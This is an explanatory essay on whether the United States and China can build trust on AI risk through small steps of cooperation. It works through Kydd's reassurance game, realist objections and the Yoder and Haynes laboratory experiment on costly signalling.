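# Building trust between the United States and China through gradual exchange

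## What does it mean to say that rivals need trust before they can cooperate?

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both governments say the technology carries dangers they share. In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a dialogue on its risks and benefits and to a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). But each side doubts the other's motives. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that earlier that month three U.S. agencies accused six Chinese firms of stealing the output of American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Beijing called the charge groundless. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that China sees an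 American "zero sum" mindset as the main problem.

Many people who want the two countries to cooperate on these dangers think that trust has to come first, and that trust grows only through small acts of cooperation kept up over time. Others answer that governments cooperate when it benefits them and they can check each other's conduct, whatever they think of each other. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly the result of people using "trust" to mean different things.

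### Trust as a probability

Political scientists who model rivalry define trust narrowly. Andrew Kydd, quoted in E-IR's *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?*, defines trust as a belief that the other side is "willing to reciprocate cooperation", and mistrust as a belief that it "prefers to exploit one's cooperation". *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) follows Kydd in treating that belief as a probability. Trust is then one government's estimate of the probability that the other would rather return cooperation than exploit it. An estimate of 0.9 is high trust and 0.1 is low trust, and either may be wrong.

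Trust in this sense is a government's estimate of the probability that its rival prefers mutual restraint, which has little to do with liking. Two presidents may get on well while their advisers put that probability near zero, and governments with opposed political systems may each conclude that the other prefers mutual restraint. Trust also differs from predictability, since a rival that cheats at every opportunity is perfectly predictable but should not be trusted at all.

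Trust also differs from confidence in verification, though people confuse the two. Verification means checking, by inspection, measurement or other evidence, that the other side is keeping an agreement. A government with excellent inspectors can sign an agreement with a state even if it has very little trust in what that state would choose to do if nobody were looking.

### The security dilemma and two kinds of state

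Distrust can do damage even when it is mistaken. Suppose a country builds missile defenses to protect its cities. Its neighbor, which relies on its own missiles to deter an attack, realizes that fewer of them would now get through and builds more. The first country sees that arsenal growing and adds interceptors. Both have spent money without becoming safer. This is a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so both compete though neither wants to. Freeman (2025), in *Toward A ‘Reassurance Spiral’ in US-China Relations*, sees such a dilemma between the United States and China, as each strengthens its deterrence against the other.

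Cooperation is difficult when a state is unsure which kind of rival it faces. A security-seeking state (some studies say "benign" or "trustworthy") would rather return the other side's cooperation than exploit it, while a greedy (or "hostile") state would rather exploit it. Yoder and Haynes, working from Kydd's model, express this difference as payoffs, with higher numbers for outcomes the state prefers.

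| Outcome for the state | Security-seeking | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other's cooperation | 1 | 2 |
| Neither side cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| The other exploits its cooperation | −1 | −1 |

Greedy and security-seeking states suffer equally when exploited, so you can't tell which kind a state is from its fear of being cheated. They differ in whether they would exploit a state that cooperated. In a single encounter, a greedy state does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other side does. A security-seeking state does best by matching the other side's choice, but it must choose without knowing what that choice is, so it has to estimate how likely the other side is to cooperate.

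These payoffs determine how much trust is enough, assuming that a security-seeking counterpart will cooperate and a greedy one will not. If the level of trust is *t*, cooperating brings a security-seeking state 2*t* − (1 − *t*) on average, and holding back brings it *t*. Cooperating is therefore the better choice when *t* is above one half.

That threshold rises with how much a state stands to lose if it cooperates and the other side does not. If that loss increases from 1 to 5 and nothing else changes, the government needs a *t* above five sixths. Whether two rivals trust each other enough to cooperate therefore depends on what they would be cooperating on.

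### Ways of working on the estimate

Reassurance refers to acts meant to convince a rival that one does not intend to harm it. Freeman treats it as a complement to deterrence that a state can attempt while keeping its defenses up. Some acts of reassurance are costly signals, which reveal intentions because a greedy state, one that wants to expand, would lose more by them than a security-seeking state. Yoder and Haynes give the examples of passing up an easy chance to expand and investing mainly in defensive technologies.

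A confidence-building measure is an agreed practice, such as advance notice or a hotline, that makes conduct more predictable without limiting weapons. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, described the proposed U.S.–China alert system for AI incidents as one such measure. An article from CISS, the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests similar measures against cyber incidents that involve AI. Despite the name, a measure such as a hotline can make a rival's conduct easier to predict without changing anyone's view of what that rival wants.

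In parallel action, each side takes a safety step for its own reasons and tells the other, without making a bargain. Neither side's step depends on the other's, so neither can complain of being cheated.

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, such as the meeting on AI that the two governments held in Geneva in May 2024. Track 2 talks involve only private experts; Joseph Montville, then at the U.S. State Department, coined the term in 1981. Track 1.5 talks bring officials and private experts together. The longest-running example on AI that CISS describes is its own Track 2 dialogue with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The two held 14 rounds between October 2019 and June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The dialogue's output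 includes a set of reports on AI terminology, which shows how basic the work can be.

### The argument in six premises

People who hold that trust must come first seldom spell out every step. Laid out in full, their reasoning runs as follows.

1. Serious cooperation exposes each side to exploitation. If one government delays a powerful model for safety reasons, the other can use the time to catch up or pull ahead. If one explains how it tests models for dangerous abilities, the other may learn something about the abilities. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, describes how this works on officials: they weigh any cooperative proposal first by whether it helps the other side (Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, is writing of both capitals). The premise does not cover exchanges of pleasantries, which expose nobody to anything.

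2. Neither side can fully detect or punish cheating. No court or police force stands above the two governments. Xiao adds that AI is complex, opaque and quick to change, which makes intentions hard to verify. The argument leans heavily on this point. Suppose, on the payoffs in the table, that inspectors caught a violation nine times in ten, early enough to avert the loss. The trust needed for cooperation would fall from one half to one eleventh, and a government could go ahead with a rival it thought very probably greedy.

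3. So each side must be confident enough of the other's intentions. This follows from the exposure and the imperfect checking. "Enough" means above the threshold for the matter in hand; nobody has to be certain, and nobody has to make friends.

4. That confidence is now low. On Xiao's account, Americans increasingly read China's AI development as a systemic challenge, while Chinese observers widely see a plan to contain their country behind American talk of security. Freeman adds that official dialogue has shrunk while the two militaries test each other's limits.

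5. Confidence rises only through observed conduct. A greedy government can profess peaceful aims as warmly as a security-seeking one, so a bare profession should leave the estimate where it was. "Only" may be a little strong. Yoder and Haynes note a theory on which leaders who publicly commit themselves to a peaceful ideology do send a signal, if their own public would punish them for abandoning it. Even then the signal comes from the cost of going back on the words.

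6. At low trust, only small steps are acceptable. Take a government that puts the probability at 0.3. On the table's payoffs, cooperating leaves it 0.4 worse off on average than holding back. Shrink the whole matter to a tenth of its size and the expected sacrifice is 0.04, which the government may think a fair price for learning how the other side behaves before something larger comes up. The article *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* recommends this course: a series of agreements, step by step, in which each side tests the other's good faith at limited cost.

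Gradualists claim that rivals need trust before they can cooperate on a large scale, and that they can build this trust through smaller agreements. A government that would never risk a large agreement at its present level of trust may risk a small one. If the other side behaves well, the government trusts it more, and a somewhat larger agreement becomes possible. This is why the argument isn't circular, even though its premises are that cooperation needs trust and that trust comes only from cooperation.

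### Three versions

The phrase "incremental trust-building" comes from Xiao's May 2026 essay *Beyond the AI Race*. She thinks the language of a "race" makes speed the priority and leads officials to read even precautions as strategic moves. She also says AI failures are becoming harder to tell from deliberate acts. A malfunction could look like a coordinated attack, and AI systems work so fast that officials would have little time to find out which it was.

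She thinks sweeping frameworks may be unrealistic under these conditions. She proposes technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel exercises to rehearse for system failures, work on shared terms, and a way to communicate about incidents. Over time, these should rebuild "a minimal level of trust", enough to manage risks while the political dispute continues.

In the six premises, a government needs trust because it is about to make itself vulnerable. Xiao argues that it also needs trust when something has just gone wrong and it has to guess why. Officials who already think the other side is greedy will be quicker to interpret an unexplained power grid failure as an attack, even if no agreement is in force. If she is right, low trust is dangerous whether or not the two countries ever try to cooperate.

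Her account has shifted, though. In March 2026, in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao called "strategic mutual trust" on AI unrealistic and said the purpose of limited cooperation was "not to establish trust, but to reduce the probability of miscalculation". The measures she listed then (exchanging information on AI failures, crisis channels, technical talks on misuse) overlap a good deal with her May list. It seems that people can favor much the same small steps while disagreeing about whether they produce trust.

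In their Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) are more definite about the order of events. They want the official dialogue to be a regular exchange between technical experts in government, covering a short list of dangers: AI that helps with cyberattacks, AI that makes it easier to build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable AI that could do catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. Each side would describe how it tests for these problems and what it does about them, without trading concessions. Red lines and limits on releasing models might come later, once the two sides have slowly built enough confidence to restore "a minimum level of trust". The dialogue would exclude export controls, restrictions on China's open-source models and Chinese access to American models.

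Others want the two governments to agree to more, and sooner. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, would aim for agreements that constrain AI development in China and, modestly, in the United States. The industry analyst Paul Triolo would have the governments define red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations. In response to both, MacCarthy and Schonander favor parallel action, an idea they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Their model is the 2024 statement in which President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping each affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They write that each government favored that restraint for its own reasons, and that the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

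The proposal does not address one difficulty. A step that a government would have taken anyway, for its own benefit, exposes it to little risk, so the step is easy to agree on when trust is low. For the same reason, a greedy state could take it too. Years of such exchange might teach the experts more about AI risks but very little about each other's governments. If so, the two countries would never reach the minimum of trust that is supposed to come before red lines. The proposal could still be worth adopting for the technical knowledge alone, but the claim that it builds trust needs a further argument.

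Freeman writes about the whole military and political relationship, of which AI is one part. Her version starts with unilateral acts, while the other two start with meetings. Each government would take steps that are politically easy at home and fit its existing policies, and the other would respond in kind. The exchange could grow into what she calls a "reassurance spiral", a security dilemma in reverse. Many of the easier steps on her lists require little more than statements by leaders.

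She takes encouragement from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged information, limited some deployments and, crucially in her view, kept the bargains they made. But she concedes that the superpowers had advantages today's rivals lack: rough equality in strategic forces, the shock of the Cuban Missile Crisis, and a shared worry about Mao's China.

### Where people disagree

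Hardly anyone denies that trust between the US and Chinese governments is low, but whether it is too low is a separate question. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* takes the more hopeful view that states with compatible aims often fail to cooperate because policy-makers misjudge the opponent's motives, and that distrust can lead them to dismiss a genuine offer. Kydd (2007), in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, argues that most of the mistrust in the Cold War, the standard example, was justified because the Soviets were not trustworthy.

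Kydd also holds that states that strongly mistrust each other can still reassure each other, provided they are in fact trustworthy. If either government today is greedy, a process of small steps that is working correctly should leave trust low.

People also disagree about whether cooperation needs trust at all. E-IR cites Barak, who draws on the conflict with the Palestinians to reject trust as a basis for agreement. He argues that leaders protect their states' interests, so negotiators should look for a deal that serves both sides. Analysts are split in the same way over the alert system for AI incidents. Chen told Lim and Kok that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at CISS, told them that the system "doesn't require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust" and needs only an acknowledgment of shared vulnerabilities.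 The two remarks may be compatible, because Chen had harder subjects in mind, such as the use of AI as a weapon, and warning a rival about an accident is much less risky than limiting one's own models.

The United States and China may disagree about whether trust must come before cooperation. Xiao wrote in March that Western security traditions tend to treat trust as something that rules, mechanisms and transparency can gradually build, whereas Chinese diplomatic culture more commonly treats it as a precondition. This is a broad generalization about two large bureaucracies, and Xiao's own proposals in May don't fit its description of the Chinese view. But if officials do think this way, Beijing could see an American offer of inspections to build trust as a demand to take a risk before there is enough trust to justify it.

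The most radical objection is that conduct cannot reveal intentions. Offensive realists, who hold that states with no authority above them must assume the worst about each other, argue that a frightened government will find any gesture large enough to reveal its intentions too dangerous to make. Smaller gestures are safe, but they reveal nothing, because a greedy state will make them too while it waits for a better moment to strike. Yoder and Haynes call this a "Goldilocks problem". Kydd replies that there is always a range of stakes between these extremes at which a security-seeking state will cooperate and a greedy one will not, and that deeper distrust only means starting with something smaller.

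## How can a small act of cooperation reveal a rival's intentions?

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) uses a mathematical game between two states that don't know each other's aims. In the game, there is always some range of stakes that distinguishes security-seeking states from greedy ones. Kydd later developed the theory in the book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*.

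### Why the cost matters

A cooperative act should change an observer's estimate of a rival's intentions only to the extent that security-seeking and greedy states differ in how likely they are to do it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 0.3 probability that its rival is security-seeking, and the rival then agrees to admit inspectors. If nine in ten security-seeking states and six in ten greedy states would agree, the estimate should rise only to 0.39. If only one in ten greedy states would agree, it should rise to 0.79.

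Costly signals work by deterring greedy states from sending them. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, notes that such a signal must be costly for a dishonest sender but might cost an honest one nothing. Yoder adds that the best-known signals of peaceful intent usually cost honest states something too, because they leave the sender more vulnerable. In Kydd's game, the signal is costly for both types, but the receiver can still use it to tell them apart.

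### The game

Each state knows whether it is security-seeking or greedy, but it can only estimate which the other is. This estimate is its level of trust, *t*. The states play two rounds, simultaneously choosing in each whether to cooperate or hold back. After the first round, each sees what the other did and revises its estimate.

The first round's payoffs equal the second's multiplied by a number, α. If α is 0.2, a state can gain or lose a fifth as much in the first round as in the second; if α is 2, twice as much. For example, each government might let the other's experts watch a safety test in the first round and limit the use of some powerful kind of AI model in the second. A government that holds back in the first round would watch the other's test but show a worthless one of its own.

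Yoder and Haynes use the following second-round payoffs, which put the preferences already described on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Outcome for the state | Security-seeking | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides cooperate | 1 | 2/3 |
| It exploits the other's cooperation | 2/3 | 1 |
| Neither side cooperates | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The other exploits its cooperation | 0 | 0 |

Changing the scale does not affect what the states would do if they met only once. A greedy state would not cooperate, and a security-seeking state that expects other security-seeking states to cooperate would still do so only if *t* is at least 1/2.

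So two security-seeking states that each put *t* at 1/3 will hold back, and each will get a payoff of 1/3. If each had known that the other was also security-seeking, they would have cooperated and got 1. The first round gives them a chance to find this out.

### When the first round separates the two types

If everyone expects security-seeking states to cooperate in the first round and greedy states to hold back, they will judge a state's type by what it does in that round. In the second round, a security-seeking state cooperates only if both sides cooperated in the first. Game theorists call this pattern a separating equilibrium if neither type could do better by departing from it. The published payoffs are enough to work out when this condition holds.

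A state gains from being seen as security-seeking only if the other side really is security-seeking, which has probability *t*. The other side then cooperates in the second round. A greedy state exploits this cooperation and a security-seeking state returns it, but both get 1 instead of 1/3. The expected gain is therefore 2*t*/3 for both types.

A small act of cooperation can reveal a rival's intentions because states with different intentions give up different amounts by cooperating. A greedy state that cooperates in the first round gives up α/3 whatever the other side does. It gets 2α/3 instead of α if the other side cooperates, and 0 instead of α/3 if the other side holds back. It won't hide its intentions by cooperating when α/3 is at least 2*t*/3, or α is at least 2*t*.

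A security-seeking state loses α/3 if the other side holds back, but gains α/3 if the other side cooperates, because it prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other side. On average, it loses α(1 − 2*t*)/3. When *t* is below 1/2, it will accept that loss in return for a gain of 2*t*/3 as long as α is no more than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

The first round therefore separates the types when

2*t* ≤ α ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

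| Trust, *t* | Smallest α that works | Largest α that works | Largest divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.11 |

These ranges fit the predictions Yoder and Haynes give for a trust of 1/3. They expect separation at α = 0.8 and α = 1, but not at α = 0.6. At α = 2, where a security-seeking state is indifferent, they expect everyone to hold back.

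Some size of step will always separate the two types of state, because a security-seeking state always loses less than a greedy one by taking the same step, by a fraction 2*t*, where *t* is the level of trust. This is the basis for Kydd's statement, which Yoder and Haynes quote, that security-seeking states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But the difference shrinks as trust falls. At a trust of 0.4, the security-seeking state loses a fifth of what the greedy one loses, so almost any substantial step will tell them apart. At 0.1, it loses four fifths as much, and the step has to be between 20 and 25 percent of the weight of what comes later.

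### Steps that are too small or too large

Below the range, greedy states have reason to pretend that they only seek security. With trust at 1/3 and α at 0.4, a greedy state would give up 0.13 by cooperating in the first round and could expect to gain 0.22 from the deception. Some greedy states then cooperate and some don't. Cooperation is therefore only weak evidence that a rival seeks security, and a security-seeking state will return it only some of the time. In the imagined safety tests, a government that planned to evade the later limits might still put on an honest demonstration, because it would give up little by doing so and could benefit much more from the limits.

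Above the range, even security-seeking states hold back. If α is 3 at the same level of trust, they lose 0.33 on average by taking the first step, for the same benefit of 0.22. Both types refuse, so a refusal doesn't show which type the rival is. If a government offers a sweeping agreement when trust is low and its rival refuses, it can't conclude that the rival is greedy, because it may have asked for too much.

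Trust above one half creates a different danger because a security-seeking state will then cooperate at any stakes, which makes it a tempting target. At a trust of 0.6, a greedy state will cooperate in the first round and cheat in the second unless the first weighs at least 1.2 times as much as the second. A step that is a good test at low trust can therefore become a poor one as trust rises. An α of 0.22 separates the types when *t* is 0.1, but when *t* is 0.2, greedy states have reason to pretend to be security-seeking at any α below 0.4. In this game, small exchanges stop being informative once trust is too high for their size, although gradualists sometimes write as if such exchanges keep adding to trust for as long as they continue.

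At every level of trust and every size of step, the game has another possible outcome, in which both states hold back in both rounds. If each expects the other to hold back no matter what, holding back is its best reply, even when both are security-seeking. Kydd sets this outcome aside, as do Yoder and Haynes. They think it unrealistic that states with enough trust would settle on an outcome that is worse for both, and Yoder and Haynes add that a cooperative first move helps the two sides coordinate on a cooperative second one. They may be right, but two governments with a long habit of rivalry might still hold back.

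### What has to be true for this to work

Kydd stated the central result in 2000: reassurance is possible if trustworthy actors are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. This condition holds for the payoffs above because both types lose the same amount when exploited, but only greedy states give up a profitable opportunity by cooperating. The condition can fail under different payoffs.

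Yoder argues that shifts in power make cooperative signals harder to believe. A rising state may cooperate today because others are strong enough to punish it, and they will be less able to do so once it has grown. Suppose a greedy state expects to grow strong enough by the second round that exploitation will be worth 4/3 to it instead of 1. Its gain from pretending rises from 2*t*/3 to *t*, so it will pretend whenever the first step's weight, α, is below 3*t*. With trust at 0.1, deterring it requires a weight of at least 0.3, but a security-seeking state refuses anything above 0.25. No first step fully separates the two types of state until trust reaches one sixth.

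The article *Hedging for Better Bets* uses a model of reassurance to argue that a declining state should practice limited containment, short of war, while it watches how the rising state behaves. Containment makes dishonest cooperation less rewarding, so any cooperation that remains is better evidence of the rising state's intentions. If this is right, some of the American policies that China resents could make Chinese cooperation easier to believe. They might also make a security-seeking China more afraid, and the case for containment depends on keeping it limited enough to avoid this.

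Yoder describes another obstacle that Kydd's game leaves out. In the game, the same preferences drive both rounds, so a state's conduct in the first helps predict its conduct in the second. Real governments want different things on different issues, and an observer may not know which of those preferences explains a cooperative act. A state with incompatible aims would like its rival to think that the cooperation concerned something the rival cares about deeply. For example, a government might work openly with others to stop terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. Almost any government has reason to fear those terrorists, so the work could be sincere and useful but still be weak evidence of what that government would do with a military advantage.

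The game also assumes that each side sees the other's move clearly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, treat misperception as a problem distinct from mistrust. It can undo an otherwise well-chosen step. If trust starts at 0.1 and the step is sized so that only security-seeking states cooperate, a cooperative act raises trust to 1 when observers see every move correctly. If observers mistake one refusal in five for cooperation, an apparent act of cooperation raises trust only to 0.36, short of the one half needed in the second round. This is a serious worry for the safety tests, where the visiting experts might not be able to tell whether they had seen the host's real methods.

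Yoder concludes that reassurance is harder than convincing a rival of one's willingness to fight, but not that it is impossible.

### The offensive realists' case

Offensive realists are more pessimistic because they assume the worst about a rival's intentions. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, John Mearsheimer argues that this fear can deter even two security-seeking states from cooperating.

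In Kydd's terms, a state that assumes the worst about its rival acts as though *t* were zero, and the range of useful first steps disappears. The rival's conduct could not restore it, because a government that gives a peaceful explanation no chance at all will never find strong enough evidence for one. "No matter how mistrustful" therefore has to mean any level of mistrust short of certainty that the rival is hostile.

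Yoder and Haynes reply that a rational state can't reason this way. If a rival does something that greedy states would probably refuse to do, the act is evidence about its intentions, and ignoring it is a mistake. They call offensive realism incoherent as a theory of rational behavior. They allow that it may describe how people actually behave, and the volunteers who played Kydd's game in their laboratory cooperated much less than the theory predicts rational players would.

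Sebastian Rosato's argument is stronger than simply assuming the worst about a rival, because it addresses the evidence available to governments. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), he contends that neither a state's domestic character nor its behavior reliably reveals its intentions, so competition will remain the norm. *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, an International Security policy brief based on the article, applies this argument to the two countries: neither can be confident that the other is peaceful, so each builds up its forces and alliances, and the other responds.

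In a later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, Rosato (2021) goes through cases that scholars have put forward as examples of trust, including Germany and Russia in Bismarck's time, the rapprochement between Britain and the United States around 1900, and the end of the Cold War. The book's theory, "intentions pessimism", is that great powers can rarely if ever be confident that their peers mean well, because the necessary information is so hard to obtain.

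Kydd was among the scholars who answered the 2014 article in print, in Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*.

Part of the disagreement is about how much confidence a government needs before it cooperates. For a single encounter with the payoffs in the table, a trust of one half is enough, so cooperation could make sense even if Rosato is right that great powers almost never become confident of each other's good intentions. But if being exploited would hurt a state far more than cooperation could help it, the state needs to be almost certain of its rival's intentions, and the lack of confidence Rosato describes is a much bigger obstacle.

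A government would also have trouble measuring the right first step. At a trust level of 0.1, the step has to carry between 20 and 25 percent of the weight of a future agreement whose terms nobody has written. The government has no unit for weighing either one, and it doesn't know exactly how much its rival trusts it. Kydd proves that the right step exists, but the proof doesn't help anybody find it. The offensive realists seem to have the stronger argument here, at least for governments that start from very deep distrust.

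### When the doubt is about the situation

Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, question whether knowing a rival's intentions is enough for cooperation. In their game, two states can fail to cooperate even though each is certain that the other would reciprocate, and certain that the other is just as certain of this.

The states are unsure about the balance between attack and defense. If military technology favors the attacker, each state gains more by exploiting a cooperative rival than by cooperating with it, so both would rather cheat. If technology favors the defender, both do best by cooperating. Each government estimates the balance for itself, and the estimates can differ slightly.

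Suppose the balance between offense and defense is a number, with values above zero favoring defense, and the two governments' estimates of it can differ by at most 1. A government whose estimate is above 1 is certain that defense has the advantage. If its estimate is above 2, it is also certain that its rival is certain of this. If its estimate is above 3, it is certain that its rival is certain that the first government is certain. However high the estimate, this chain of assurance eventually reaches a government whose estimate is low enough that it holds back.

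A government with a slightly higher estimate holds back too, because it worries that its rival thinks attack is certainly favored. A government with a still higher estimate holds back because it worries that its rival has that worry. Suppose that a government needs to be 60 percent confident that its rival will cooperate. To be that confident that the rival doesn't think attack is certainly favored, it needs an estimate of at least −0.8. To be that confident that the rival is similarly confident about it, it needs at least −0.6. Each further step raises the required estimate by another 0.2, without end, so no estimate is high enough. Both states hold back, even when defense has an enormous advantage and both of them know it.

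This happens only if the confidence required is more than one half. With Yoder and Haynes's payoffs it is exactly one half, so the result would apply if being exploited were even slightly worse than in the table. Acharya and Ramsay offer the infinite chain of beliefs, which no government actually reasons through, as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about how their rivals see them.

Letting the two governments talk first, without penalty, didn't produce cooperation in either of two versions of the model. In one, one government could choose from any finite list of messages. In the other, both could send one of two messages, and the gain from returning cooperation instead of exploiting it was small. A government that intends to hold back still wants its rival to cooperate, so it will send whatever message would bring that about. Its message therefore doesn't reveal whether it intends to cooperate.

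Acharya and Ramsay think their assumptions fit the approach of the First World War, when states misjudged the balance between attack and defense, but not the Second, when Germany wanted to overturn the existing order. They note that other economists have found settings in which free talk helps, and they leave open whether a richer form of talk would help in their own. They also suspect that costly signals would work in many situations. Yoder and Haynes make the same point in defending Kydd, arguing that a game that allows only free talk can't refute a theory about costly signals.

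That seems right as a defense of Kydd, but it leaves a gap in the larger argument for trust-building. Nobody knows whether a lead in AI would let one country overpower another before it could respond. If Washington and Beijing have different fears about this, each could trust the other's intentions and still worry that the other will feel forced to move first. They would need to compare their views of the technology as well as reassure each other about their motives.

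### A minimum of trust

Kydd's most optimistic conclusion, that security-seeking states can escape any level of distrust, also depends on the states being able to choose the size of the first step. One recent model of how domestic policy affects trust between states begins with a version in which they can't, because they face the same high-stakes choice in both rounds. In that version, below a certain level of trust, the only possible outcome is that neither state cooperates in either round.

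The payoffs in the table give the same kind of result. If the two rounds have equal stakes (α = 1), a security-seeking state will take the first step only when its trust, *t*, is at least 1/4. With less trust, it holds back in the first round, learns nothing, and so holds back again in the second. More generally, if the smallest available step has a weight of α, security-seeking states need a trust of at least α/(2 + 2α) to take it. The minimum is 1/6 when the smallest step is half as large as the second round, so states could separate at a trust of 0.2 if they shrank the first step to that size. The minimum falls to about 0.08 when the smallest step is a fifth as large as the second round, and it approaches zero only if steps can become arbitrarily small.

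Both findings can be correct because Kydd assumes that a smaller step is always available, while the equal-stakes model doesn't allow one. Adjustable stakes are not a complete answer, though, since the minimum of one sixth in the example of the rising state remained whatever the size of the step.

A minimum can also prevent cooperation because of the other side's distrust. A government may be fairly confident that its rival is security-seeking but hold back because it knows the rival does not trust it and expects the rival to hold back out of fear. Yoder and Haynes assume equal trust for convenience and report that Kydd gets the same substantive results without that assumption. With the payoffs used here, getting those results when trust is unequal requires a step that exposes the two sides to different amounts of risk. If one state's trust is 0.1 and the other's is 0.3, the first needs a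 step between 0.2 and 0.25 and the second needs one between 0.6 and 1.5. No single α falls in both ranges, so the more trusting side would have to risk more.

A government can get around the minimum by acting where its rival has little power to exploit the act, as Gorbachev did with reforms inside the Soviet Union. When the two governments deal with each other, much depends on whether they can divide what they do into small steps. They can do this with an exchange of safety tests, starting with one old model or one kind of danger. A promise to delay a leading model is harder to divide, because even a short delay may be enough for the other side to catch up.

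## Why does trust build slowly and break quickly?

In Kydd's game, a step of the right size can take an observer from deep distrust to complete trust in a single round. When volunteers played the game for money, even steps of the right size raised trust much less, and many players who would have gained by taking such a step refused to.

### The game with real players

Yoder and Haynes ran 18 sessions at Purdue University with 321 volunteers, almost all undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations. Each session had 24 to 43 games. For each game, a computer paired the players at random, made each of them security-seeking or greedy, and set their starting level of trust at 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3.

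Players played Kydd's two rounds for money, and each could win up to a dollar in the second. The first round's weight relative to the second, α, was 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2. Between the rounds, each player guessed the other's type, with a 50-cent prize for a correct guess, and said how sure they were.

Yoder and Haynes made the experiment more favorable to the theory. In a trial run with trust at 1/3 only, players had cooperated far less than predicted, so they added higher levels of trust. The full experiment had 18 combinations of trust and stakes. The theory predicts that security-seeking players will cooperate in the first round in 17 of them, and that every pair of these players will cooperate in the second round in 14.

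As the theory predicted, security-seeking pairs reached cooperation in the second round most often when the first-round stakes (α) were moderate. Greedy players became much less willing to cooperate as soon as α rose from 0.2 to 0.4, while security-seeking players cooperated at about the same rate up to 0.6 and less often after that, so the two types behaved most differently in the middle of the range.

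Kydd's theory predicted far more cooperation than the players achieved. Across all levels of trust, the highest rate of second-round cooperation between security-seeking players was just over 40 percent, at α = 0.6. With trust at 2/3, where the theory predicts that all such pairs will succeed, the rate peaked at 54 percent. With trust at 1/3 and α between 0.4 and 1, between 60 and 80 percent of the pairs failed, though the theory predicts that every pair will succeed when α is 0.8 or 1. Yoder and Haynes don't think these results refute Kydd's logic, since in his own model the range of useful steps narrows as trust falls. But the results count against his claim that security-seeking states can always reassure each other, however deep their mistrust.

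Much of the shortfall came from security-seeking players who held back when cooperating was the better choice, even given how other players actually behaved. In those situations, they held back 43.4 percent of the time. With trust at 2/3 and α at 0.6, players who cooperated first earned 91 cents on average, while those who held back earned 65.

Dislike of risk may explain some of this, but the players who held back also learned less. When they saw the other player cooperate, their trust rose by 0.189 on average, compared with 0.254 among players who had cooperated themselves. They guessed the other player's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who had cooperated. Practice didn't help either, as behavior hardly changed between the early and late games of a session. Yoder and Haynes conclude that assuming the worst is a trait some people have and others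 lack. If they are right, how quickly two governments come to trust each other depends partly on who is in office.

Undergraduates playing for a dollar are weak evidence of how officials make national security decisions. Yoder and Haynes cite research by Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz in which students and military officers made quite different decisions. Yoder and Haynes respond that many of their own players were majors in a highly ranked economics program, who probably understood the game better than most people would. If officials reason even more carefully, the pattern should still hold, but cooperation might be more common.

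That seems a fair answer, but trust was also easier in the laboratory in one respect. Players knew the exact odds that a stranger was greedy and had no history with that stranger. Governments have to guess the odds, and decades of grievances can influence how American and Chinese officials guess.

### How many good acts does it take?

The experiment gives a rough idea of how much a single cooperative act should change an observer's mind. Security-seeking players made just under 60 percent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest. Because the three starting levels of trust average one half, these shares convert roughly into odds. Cooperation at the lowest stakes multiplies the odds that a rival is security-seeking by about 1.5 (60 divided by 40), and cooperation at the highest multiplies them by about 5.7 (85 divided by 15).

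A government with a trust of 0.1 puts the odds at 1 to 9. For its trust to reach 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, those odds have to rise 81-fold.

| Cooperative acts seen | Trust if the acts are cheap | Trust if the acts are costly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.46 | above 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.74 | above 0.99 |
| 11 | 0.91 | above 0.99 |

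Building trust takes about 11 acts that give up little, or 3 that give up a lot. If the two governments manage one exchange a year, the smaller acts would take about 11 years, longer than any American president can expect to serve.

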